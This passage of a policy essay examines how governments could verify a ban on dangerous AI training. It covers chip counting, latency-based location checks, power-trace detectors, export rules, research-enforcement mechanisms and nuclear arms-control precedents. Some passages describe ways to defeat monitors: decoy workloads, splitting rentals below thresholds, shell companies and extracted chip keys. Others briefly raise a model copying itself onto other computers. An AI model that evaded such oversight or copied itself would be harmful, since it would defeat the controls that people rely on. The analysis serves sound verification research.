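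Deleting the model would not restore the earlier situation, because somebody may have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived. Stolen uranium might leave a shortfall that inspectors could notice, but copying a file leaves the original intact. Training also routinely creates many copies, since developers run the model on many groups of chips at once and regularly save its weights in case something fails.

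Tamper-proof training records would help, but they might not capture everything. Attackers may be able to work out a model's weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer's own staff would find this easier than outsiders. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Until it is solved, a rival has good reason to distrust a promise to delete a dangerous model, and perhaps to keep a dangerous model of its own.

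The problem would be worse if a model could copy itself and find its own computers. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses, including shutting down the global internet and using electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

### What still takes a great many chips

Small groups still don't seem about to overtake the largest companies. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Companies use much of their computing to serve customers, so these figures don't show how much a new model requires. But companies probably wouldn't compete so hard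 for chips if a few skilled engineers could get the same results with sixteen.

The first system with a given dangerous ability will therefore probably appear in a large data centre, where a government could prevent it by monitoring such sites. This is the best argument for inspecting large sites even if small ones escape inspection.

A small cluster also can't run a model on a very large scale. Suppose a model uses all of its trillion weights for each token, which takes about 2 × 10^12 operations. Sixteen H100s at half speed could produce at most 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 AI agents each writing 50 tokens a second. Memory limits would probably reduce that number, while models that use only some of their weights for each token could raise it. Eighty agents could greatly help someone design a weapon, but they are far fewer than a company could use to automate its research, or than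 a rogue AI might need to overpower everyone else. The scarcity of chips therefore protects better against runaway research than against misuse by a small group.

That protection depends on where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that a lot of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading labs, so watching a few famous companies would not be enough. Much of the other hardware is presumably in large data centres, which inspectors could find.

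### Measurements that would settle it

The most useful measurement would be the least compute needed to reach a fixed dangerous ability, such as a set score on a hacking test. Government laboratories could measure this each year by training models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. They should train them both with and without data from a stronger model, to find out how much catching up depends on distillation. If the compute needed without such data fell by a factor of only two or three a year, it would take at least five years before sixteen chips could train a model as capable as today's frontier models, and a ban could rely on watching large sites until then. If it fell tenfold a year, that period would be less than three years.

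An experiment could also test how well research works on little hardware. Some teams would get eight H100s for six months, others would get a thousand, and all would try to make training more efficient. The experimenters would then check which teams' improvements still worked in a large training run. Including teams of AI agents would show how much the results depend on human skill.

Governments need to estimate the largest number of chips they could have missed, as well as count those they have found. They could compare factory records with inspection results, and hide some test clusters to see how many the inspectors miss. For training over the internet, the size of the largest run each year matters, and so does the efficiency lost when a run is spread across hundreds of sites. To measure how far models that run on consumer hardware lag behind the leading models, testers should use private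 questions about dangerous skills, since developers can tune small models to do well on public tests.

Finding out how much compute a dangerous system takes will be harder. Barnett warns that there may be no clear point of no return, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it or translate test scores into a level of risk. Researchers could get part of the answer by testing existing models of many sizes to find the smallest that gives a novice real help with an attack. If the true requirement is 10^25 operations rather than 10^26, the sixteen-chip group would be ready about two years sooner at the threefold rate, and about seven months sooner at the sixtyfold rate.

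## What inspectors would have to watch

Even if a government knows how small a dangerous project can be, it still has to find the people running one. It may be able to do that by monitoring machines without monitoring people, depending on what the rule forbids and how good the instruments are.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) breaks verification into four jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that a declared model came from the training its developer describes, that it has the properties the rule requires, that known data centres are doing no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A careful cheat will exploit whichever job the inspectors do worst, so if they catch 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the cheat will hide a data centre.

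The study covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they found at that scale, but many of the devices had not yet been built or seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. A year later, Barnett still thought chip monitoring needed to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

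| Whom it watches | Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Production records, satellite images, power data | Available, though no AI treaty uses them yet |
| Facilities | Location checks built into chips | Proposed for the next generation of chips |
| Facilities | Sensors that tell training from inference | Prototypes |
| Facilities | Devices that record a cluster's data traffic | Designs |
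| Firms | Checks on who rents chips | In US law |
| Firms | Automated review of a developer's code | Proposed, based on tools that programmers already use |
| Named specialists | Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Ready to use, but with unknown effectiveness |
| Potentially the whole population | Screening what people ask AI models | Companies screen their own users, but nobody can prove to an inspector that this covers every chip |

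### Finding the chips

Because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, governments can count the chips those factories ship and subtract the ones inspectors have located or seen destroyed. The remainder is what inspectors still have to find. This works best for new chips. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records, so inspectors may never account for some that went missing in the past.

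A location check could show whether a chip is still roughly where its owner says it is:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip takes two milliseconds to reply to a server, it is at most 300 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in Beijing. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

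The check locates the key rather than the chip itself, so someone who extracted the key could answer from another device. It also can't show which building the chip is in.

Power use helps inspectors find large sites. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which requires substations and cooling systems that a satellite can photograph. Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts, as much as two or three home car chargers. To find them by their power use, an electricity company would have to search the records of ordinary customers.

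Barnett suggests that satellite images, power data and supply-chain paperwork could partly replace visits to military sites that governments will not open. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

### Telling training from inference

After locating the chips, inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for. Training produces a recognisable pattern in a chip's power use, especially during the optimiser update, which adjusts the model's weights.

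In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing to a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four ways, but the 97% figure applies only to the undisguised work.

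A 3% error rate would be a nuisance in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips were all running only inference and the classifier misread 3% of them as training, it would wrongly flag 300 chips every five seconds. Inspectors could average many readings, but that helps only if the errors are random.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that power readings may not reliably distinguish training from other work. It tested three detection rules on five workloads that looked like training but were not, including inference requests that arrived in a regular rhythm. Every rule classed all five as training in at least 97% of traces. Two of the rules also often missed asynchronous training, in which parts of a cluster do not wait for one another, detecting it in 59% and 47% of traces. The third rule detected it in every trace.

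One decoy was especially awkward because it ran the optimiser update and then discarded the result. An alarm therefore shows that a chip is following a training-like schedule, but not necessarily that anyone is training a model. A cheat could run decoys for months until inspectors stopped taking alarms seriously.

Inspectors could ask operators to declare their work in advance, and would then only have to check whether the power use matched the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses counters already built into the chips, so inspectors would not have to install new sensors. But the operator controls the computers that report those counters, so rival governments might not trust the readings.

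Data traffic contains more information than power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device, still only a schematic design, that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides could check it later. Traffic is more sensitive because it can include customers' data, while a power reading mostly shows what type of work a chip is doing.

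### Checking who rents the chips

Checks on customers have gone from proposal to law. Before November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to official opinions from 2009 and 2014, which held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export restrictions.

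The rule took effect on November 19. It requires a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 H100s at about 16,000 units each. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

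Exporters and data centres therefore have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's requirement for "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had already made some licences conditional on screening remote users, and applicants had to list those with ties to China, Russia and six other places.

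This is fairly mild surveillance. It covers companies and their owners, and nobody has to read a customer's prompts or code. But the rule was written to contain rival countries, so it would do little to enforce a ban on dangerous training. It treats a Chinese company the same whether the company is building a translation tool or a cyberweapon, and it leaves an American company free to train either.

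The threshold is also high for that purpose. In a year at half speed, 750 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, twelve times the limit in the draft treaty. The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, but a company could perhaps rent slightly less than the threshold from each of several unconnected operators. It could also hide behind a shell company, since the duty to get a licence depends on what the exporter knows. A safety rule would need a lower threshold, and many more customers would have to answer questions about what they were doing.

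### Why a long halt would restrict research

Better algorithms would gradually make a fixed cap on training compute obsolete. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in five years a training run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today. A halt lasting decades would therefore need a cap that keeps falling, limits on algorithm research, or both.

Since eight chips can be enough to develop a new algorithm, inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as machines. According to Scher, the number of people watched could range from thousands, if the group includes only technical staff at leading AI companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer and everyone who works for an AI chip company. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate.

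Suppose inspectors interview each member of a small profession, 30,000 researchers, for two hours, twice a year. If an interviewer can spend 1,000 hours a year in interviews, the job takes 120 interviewers. Interviewing 20 million people on the same schedule would take 80,000 interviewers, who would make up a large new security service.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's June 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing research limits, in four groups. Five of the mechanisms, such as educating researchers about the rules, would encourage compliance or prevent violations without directly verifying anything.

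| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; polygraphs; stings |
| Declared high-risk organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; monitoring of chip-design tools; monitoring of chip factories; signed statements from several employees; registration of research plans; review before publication; education; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; controlled workplaces |
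| Use of declared chips (5) | Review of training for new methods; monitoring of inference; review of training data; detection of banned experiments; limits on which models chips may run |
| Non-proliferation (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping algorithms and data secret |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best means of finding covert projects. Governments could quickly set up secure channels for informers, and could offer them and their families asylum. Whistleblowing is one of the least intrusive measures because it relies on what people already know. Searching for unknown targets is more intrusive, because an agency has to examine the communications, purchases or movements of many people who have done nothing wrong.

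Search warrants are narrower because they require some suspicion. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country approve them, to prevent a government from protecting its own lab or a foreign power from abusing the process.

Polygraphs would be a poor way to screen researchers. Scientists have not established that they are reliable for this purpose, although the CIA and NSA require them for staff. Suppose a test catches 80% of violators but also flags 10% of honest people. Among 30,000 researchers, ten of them violators, it would flag eight violators and about 3,000 innocent people. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example that would mean investigating about a tenth of the researchers.

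Undercover officers could expose willing participants before a real project recruits them, for example by offering them jobs in a fake illegal project. Such stings could also make researchers suspicious of every unusual job offer and of colleagues who want to discuss forbidden ideas.

Inspectors could see much more inside organisations that had declared themselves. Scher proposes having AI systems check code, experiment logs and research documents for banned work. Inspectors might also oversee monitoring software on employees' computers, or require staff to work in secure rooms without personal devices. Inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, which is a precedent for placing resident auditors in AI organisations. However, nuclear inspectors mainly check equipment and procedures, while these auditors would be judging people's ideas.

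Reviewing research plans and papers would affect academic life most. Computer scientists often publish their code and results freely, but those in sensitive fields would need permission first. Officials would also have to predict what a piece of research might lead to, which Scher admits is inherently difficult.

The draft treaty's check for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs looks more promising. It could expose a hidden lab's discovery even if inspectors hadn't found the lab, unless the lab had its own large hidden cluster.

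Monitoring inference means applying classifiers to users' prompts and to models' tool use and answers. AI companies already do this to detect other kinds of misuse. A cooperative company could easily extend it to banned research, but it would be hard to prove to outsiders that every chip was being monitored. It would also subject a large number of ordinary users to monitoring, because the classifiers have to scan innocent conversations to distinguish them from banned research.

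If chips could run only approved models, inspectors would not have to read conversations. They could approve models that lack research skills, but nobody can yet reliably show that a model lacks a skill. Scher compares this kind of restriction to digital rights management, the software locks on films and games, which has a poor record.

### Checking compliance without seeing everything

Some of these measures could reveal much less than they appear to require. An automated code review might work as follows:

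1. The developer and the inspectors agree on a reviewing program and on what it should look for.
2. They install it on a computer that neither side can alter alone.
3. The developer submits its code and logs.
4. The program examines them and releases only a finding, such as "no banned methods".
5. Human inspectors ask to see more only if the program finds a likely violation.

A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information, so a million reviews could leak at most a million bits, while the weights of a large model take up about eight trillion. But one bit can be valuable. If an alarm shows that a company is using a new training method, its rivals learn that a better method exists.

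The inspectors also need to know that the developer submitted all its code, and that nobody tricked or sabotaged the reviewing program. False alarms also reduce privacy. If the program raised a false alarm in one review out of a thousand, human inspectors would examine 1,000 lawful projects for every million reviews.

Inspectors can use cryptographic proofs to answer narrower questions. The developer first publishes a short digital fingerprint of its model, which would change if the weights changed. When the model answers a prompt, the developer's computer also produces a proof that the answer came from the model with that fingerprint. An inspector checks the proof against the fingerprint. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the inspector learns nothing else about the weights.

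The main obstacle has been the computing time such proofs take. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. It relies on the observation that models with sufficiently different outputs also differ in the intermediate numbers they calculate, so checking those numbers can expose a substitute model. How much the check reveals depends on how many of the numbers the inspector sees.

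The same paper gives another protocol in which two servers run the model and at least one is honest. Two rival governments could each supply a server, but each server would need a copy of the model. These methods prove only which model produced an answer. They don't show how the developer trained the model, whether it is dangerous, or what other chips are doing.

Inspectors could also visit a data centre without getting full access to it. Sensors would estimate how much computing the site had done, and the operator's declared jobs would have to account for all of it. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen pieces of those jobs on a small cluster that both sides guarded, and compare the results with the operator's. Only the result of that comparison would leave the building.

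If a fraction *f* of the pieces is false and inspectors rerun *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false piece is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of work that is false | Pieces to rerun for 95% detection | Pieces to rerun for 99.9% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 690 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 69,000 |

Detecting a violation with near-certainty only slightly more than doubles the inspectors' work, but detecting one a tenth the size takes ten times as much. This is one reason these methods suit large training runs much better than small experiments. Physical measurements have the same limitation, because a small job can fall within their margin of error.

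None of these designs can hide a data centre's size or power use, which an army might want to keep secret. They also can't stop the people who control the reviewing program from changing what it looks for. A program that searches prompts for banned AI research would need very few changes to search them for protest plans. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that a monitoring device can carry out. The same rule could apply to software updates, as long as the parties were really independent.

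### When prevention becomes intrusive

State prevention can mostly leave people alone while a violation requires more chips than anyone can hide, while inspectors can recognise it by watching the chips, and while governments will tolerate some errors. Six developments would undermine those conditions:

| Development | Why watching large sites is no longer enough | Whom inspectors would have to watch |
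|---|---|---|
| A small, undetected cluster can do dangerous work | There are too many possible sites | Small firms, universities and eventually people at home |
| The law bans ideas as well as machines | People can develop an idea without a data centre | Researchers and their work |
| Dangerous weights are already public | Running a model takes few chips | Anyone who could run a copy |
| AI automates research | A project needs few human specialists, and the work looks like ordinary inference | Users of capable models |
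| Governments distrust one another | Each government doubts the other's devices and reports | Staff at companies and secret state sites |
| Governments demand near-certain detection | Even a small gap in coverage is unacceptable | People whom inspectors have no reason to suspect |

Inspectors would have far more sites to watch if they had to cover small clusters. Epoch AI put the world's chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, which would make 157 sites if they were all in clusters of 100,000, but almost a million if they were in clusters of sixteen. The draft treaty avoids this by exempting clusters that small, which is reasonable only while they can't be used to do anything catastrophic.

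Published model weights are probably the hardest development to deal with. A government can lower the limit on unmonitored chips, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It would have to monitor every computer able to run the model or accept that some people will use it.

Automated research is less clear-cut. Scher points out that AI systems are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but that monitoring them raises fewer moral and legal objections. The point about objections holds for an AI agent working alone in a company's data centre. When a person is working with the agent, inspectors can't read what it wrote without learning a good deal about what the person said.

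Governments that distrust each other could avoid surveillance by switching off or disconnecting their chips and letting rival inspectors confirm it, which Barnett describes as a last resort. This would protect privacy very well, since an idle chip has no prompts or code to read, but it would mean giving up the benefits of using existing models. To keep those benefits, governments would have to reveal more about what their chips were doing.

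Inspectors can become more certain about a known data centre by checking more samples, but to become more certain that no hidden site exists, they have to search places and people that look less and less suspicious. A government that insisted on finding every project might therefore end up with mass surveillance, even if each extra search seemed modest.

These developments also reinforce one another. A research ban could be unintrusive if it only had to cover companies with large clusters, but not if an AI agent could do the research on eight chips. Governments would then have to search much more widely or tolerate some illegal research.

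### Tests of how much privacy can survive

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for teams that try to defeat the monitoring. In a good first experiment, one team would hide training runs among the ordinary jobs in a working data centre over several months, while separate groups of inspectors tried to find them. The first group would see only power data, the second would also see data traffic, and the third would see code as well. If the first two groups found nearly all the large runs, inspectors would have little reason to demand the code.

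The experiment should also count false alarms, since each one could expose a lawful project to human inspectors. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms affect fewer than one job in 10,000, the inspectors would have to check about 30,000 honest jobs without a single false alarm. The sample should include unusual jobs, such as inference with a regular rhythm, because testing only ordinary ones might make the detector look better than it is.

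To measure what a dishonest inspector could learn, experimenters could give another team everything the inspectors saw and reward it for each trade secret or customer detail it recovered. To test automated code review, they could plant disguised versions of banned algorithms in a large body of legitimate code and let programmers and AI systems try to fool the reviewer.

Interviews need testing as well, because nobody knows how well they would work. A trial could pay volunteers to run small projects and hide them from interviewers, who would also question researchers with nothing to hide. If the interviewers did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart, governments would have no good reason to impose interviews on tens of thousands of people.

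In the most important test for civil liberties, one of the parties running the system would secretly try to make the reviewing program search for something else, such as the names of journalists, and the others would try to detect it. If the others failed, people's privacy would depend on the good intentions of whoever maintained the software.

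## What arms control between states shows

States have inspected one another's weapons for more than half a century, watching equipment instead of people. Yudkowsky and Soares find this record encouraging. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight.

Four regimes cover most arms control between states. None of them monitors the general population, and they differ greatly in how much they detect.

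| | Nuclear safeguards | New START | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Nuclear material | Deployed warheads, missiles, bombers and launchers | Declared weapons and certain industrial chemicals | Nothing |
| Who inspects | An international agency with over 275 inspectors | Each side's own inspectors | An international agency with about 500 staff | Nobody |
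| Inspections | 3,136 field checks in 2023 | Up to 18 a year by each side | Roughly 240 industrial inspections a year before the pandemic | None |
| How intrusive | Records, seals, cameras and dust samples | Short-notice visits to military bases | Visits to chemical plants, and a right to demand access anywhere | Annual reports that many members don't send |
| Best-known miss | Iraq's bomb programme before 1991 | None known | Part of Syria's programme | The Soviet programme |
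| Who punishes | UN Security Council | The other side | Member states and the Security Council | Security Council |

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The other three regimes are still in force.

### Auditing nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear industries. The IAEA compares its basic method to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's books with the government's reports, then count, weigh and measure the material to confirm that it is there. They use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a trace of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal undeclared work.

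Nuclear inspection takes relatively few people. In 2023 the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and about €190 million. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field, or about ten for each of the 1,367 facilities and other locations under safeguards. The same number of days would give 157 AI data centres, each with 100,000 H100s, 91 days of inspection a year. But if the world's AI chips were in clusters of sixteen, spending ten days at each cluster would take almost 200,000 inspectors.

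The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. In 2023 the agency had 235,939 significant quantities under safeguards. If it lost track of one part in ten thousand, about 24 bombs' worth would be unaccounted for, although most of the material under safeguards would need a lot of further processing before it could be used in a bomb.

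In 1992 an IAEA audit found that plutonium samples from North Korea contradicted the government's account of how much it had produced. The discovery led to a deal that froze plutonium production for eight years, but the deal did not secure lasting compliance. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq. During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of the country's main nuclear centre while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. Outsiders learned the scale of this work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

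The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Joining is voluntary, and 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no protocol in force in mid-2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For 2024, the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of 190 states. In most of the others, it could confirm what the government had declared but could not rule out undeclared material or activities.

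If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. An IAEA (2026) report lists six Council resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Iran went on enriching uranium, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

### Counting warheads without seeing them

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains how inspectors checked the number. They chose one missile at short notice, and the host had to show how many warheads it carried. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without studying their design. Every missile also had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled intercontinental missile left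 the factory, which helped American satellites track it.

The negotiators mostly limited things that each side could check. They left out warheads in storage, which are much easier to hide than missiles. The draft AI treaty makes a similar compromise by exempting small clusters, but unlike a stored warhead, an AI on a small cluster could copy itself onto other people's computers.

The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* fairly calls the treaty's verification "highly intrusive", though it intruded on military staff at declared bases, not on civilians. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reported 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications since 2011.

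Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. Both governments then relied on "national technical means", the treaties' name for satellites and other intelligence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), that intelligence was enough for the State Department to judge that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, though the department found no large-scale activity above the limits.

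Two hostile governments therefore seem to have stayed close to a limit for several years without inspectors. This was possible because missiles are large and each side was already spying heavily on the other's armed forces. Scher notes that American–Russian treaties since the 1970s have explicitly allowed such monitoring and forbidden either side to interfere with it. Arms control has avoided mass surveillance of citizens, but it has depended on a great deal of espionage.

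The world had 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. The Nuclear Threat Initiative attributes the reduction partly to several treaties, but the end of the Cold War probably contributed at least as much.

### The inspection nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), watched members destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which they finished doing in 2023. It also inspects ordinary factories, because some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used in pesticides, plastics and inks.

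The convention has a much stronger measure for suspicious sites, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. Member states told the OPCW's staff in 2003 to stay ready to conduct one, and the OPCW (2025) was still reporting on its readiness.

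Governments have several reasons to hesitate before requesting a challenge inspection. A mistaken accusation makes them look foolish, and even a correct one may expose their spies. Either way, the accused state might demand to inspect their bases in return. A government considering a challenge inspection of a rival's AI laboratory would have the same worries.

The procedure would also be slow for AI. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Chemical residues may well survive four and a half days of scrubbing, but someone could copy a terabyte of model weights over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours and then wipe the original.

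Syria shows how much a determined government can hide even from inspectors already in the country. It joined the convention in 2013 under threat of air strikes and declared a weapons programme. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, writes that the programme was thought to have been eliminated by 2016, but that OPCW investigators later proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The investigators did not find the whole programme behind those attacks.

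Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new one let inspectors in. The OPCW (2026) says its staff have visited 20 locations since March 2025, at least two of which Syria may have been obliged to declare. In Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a UN official says that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. The inspectors made progress because the new government wanted them to succeed; their equipment had not improved dramatically.

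### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no system for checking whether members complied. The Soviet Union had helped to launch the treaty, yet secretly ran a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected what had happened, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the plant. Western governments began to understand the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

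This should worry anyone who expects whistleblowers to expose a secret AI project. If each of 30,000 people had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of informing in a given year, someone would almost certainly have informed in the first year. But the expanded programme had been running for about sixteen years when Pasechnik left. Most of its staff knew only a small part of the work, and the state could punish anyone who talked.

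Negotiators later spent years drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger biodefence work and trade secrets without catching cheats. Biology is indeed hard to inspect, because vaccine and weapons plants can use much the same equipment and anyone with a vial of bacteria can grow more.

### Proving compliance without inviting attack

The American objection is one case of a general problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals could often save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm, but that the necessary inspections make agreement difficult. An inspection must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it shows the rival where and how to attack.

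Suppose a country could hide a banned weapon at any of 100 military sites. Its rival will sign a treaty only if inspectors have an 80% chance of finding the weapon, so they must inspect 80 sites. If exposing more than 50 sites would leave the country open to a surprise attack, no number of inspections satisfies both. The two governments can reach a deal only if inspectors learn less at each site, or if the country has other forces that would survive an attack.

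New START met both conditions. The covers hid the warheads' design. Each side also had submarines at sea whose positions it did not reveal, so knowing the location of every missile silo was not enough to win a war.

Iraq after 1991, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, met neither condition. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors even after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons. To find out what remained, inspectors had to investigate the security services that kept him in power. He had some reason to be suspicious, because American intelligence used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on those services, and American and British aircraft bombed some of their buildings in December 1998.

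Iran is making a similar argument now. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. A joint statement by Western governments, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), says the IAEA has been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten bombs. The IAEA (2026) reports that it aims to detect the diversion of a single bomb's worth within one month.

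*Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, gives Tehran's view that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuing attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say there is no technical obstacle. To prove that it still has its uranium, Iran would have to show inspectors where it is, and a government that learned the location could bomb it. But a government secretly building a weapon would give the same excuse. The IAEA has concluded that Iran did run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

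The trade-off between inspection and secrecy may be easier to manage for AI data centres than for uranium. Large data centres are already visible in satellite images, so inspections would reveal little about their location. Code, military uses and weak points in the cooling or security systems would be more sensitive. Inspection methods that release only a yes-or-no answer could protect the code, but inspectors would still have to get close to the machines.

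### The fear of a central authority

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed the first plan for nuclear control. Under it, a single international authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, which Baruch adapted, gave a good reason for letting only an international authority run dangerous nuclear plants. It argued that inspectors probably could not keep up with competing national programmes, because they would have to work out what each plant was really for. If only the authority could run such plants, the existence of any other would prove a violation.

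Baruch added that no country should be able to veto a punishment. The United States would give up its bombs after the system was working. The Soviet government would have to accept an American monopoly for an unknown period, and then an authority that would probably answer to a pro-American majority. Foreign officials would also run mines and reactors inside the Soviet Union, a very closed country. The Soviet Union proposed that everyone destroy their bombs first and arrange inspections later, which the United States found just as unacceptable. Talks stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

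Stalin was already building that bomb, so a better plan might have failed too. But China or the United States could easily have the same fear about AI. An organisation with the sole right to build advanced AI would be far more powerful than one that ran reactors, and each government would worry that its rival controlled it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem by leaving data centres with their owners and letting each country gather its own evidence.

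### How far AI chips resemble uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They point out that chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make, and that governments can track them. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

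That is a good argument for tracking chips today. But physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas AI is closer to Toner's imaginary bomb, which took less uranium every year. If the 8 kilograms of plutonium fell each year to a third of the previous year's amount, 33 grams would be enough after five years.

Chips are easier for inspectors to control than uranium in one respect, because a hidden stock of chips would slowly fail, while highly enriched uranium from the 1950s still works. If governments controlled the factories that make replacement chips, a hidden stock would become somewhat less dangerous over time.

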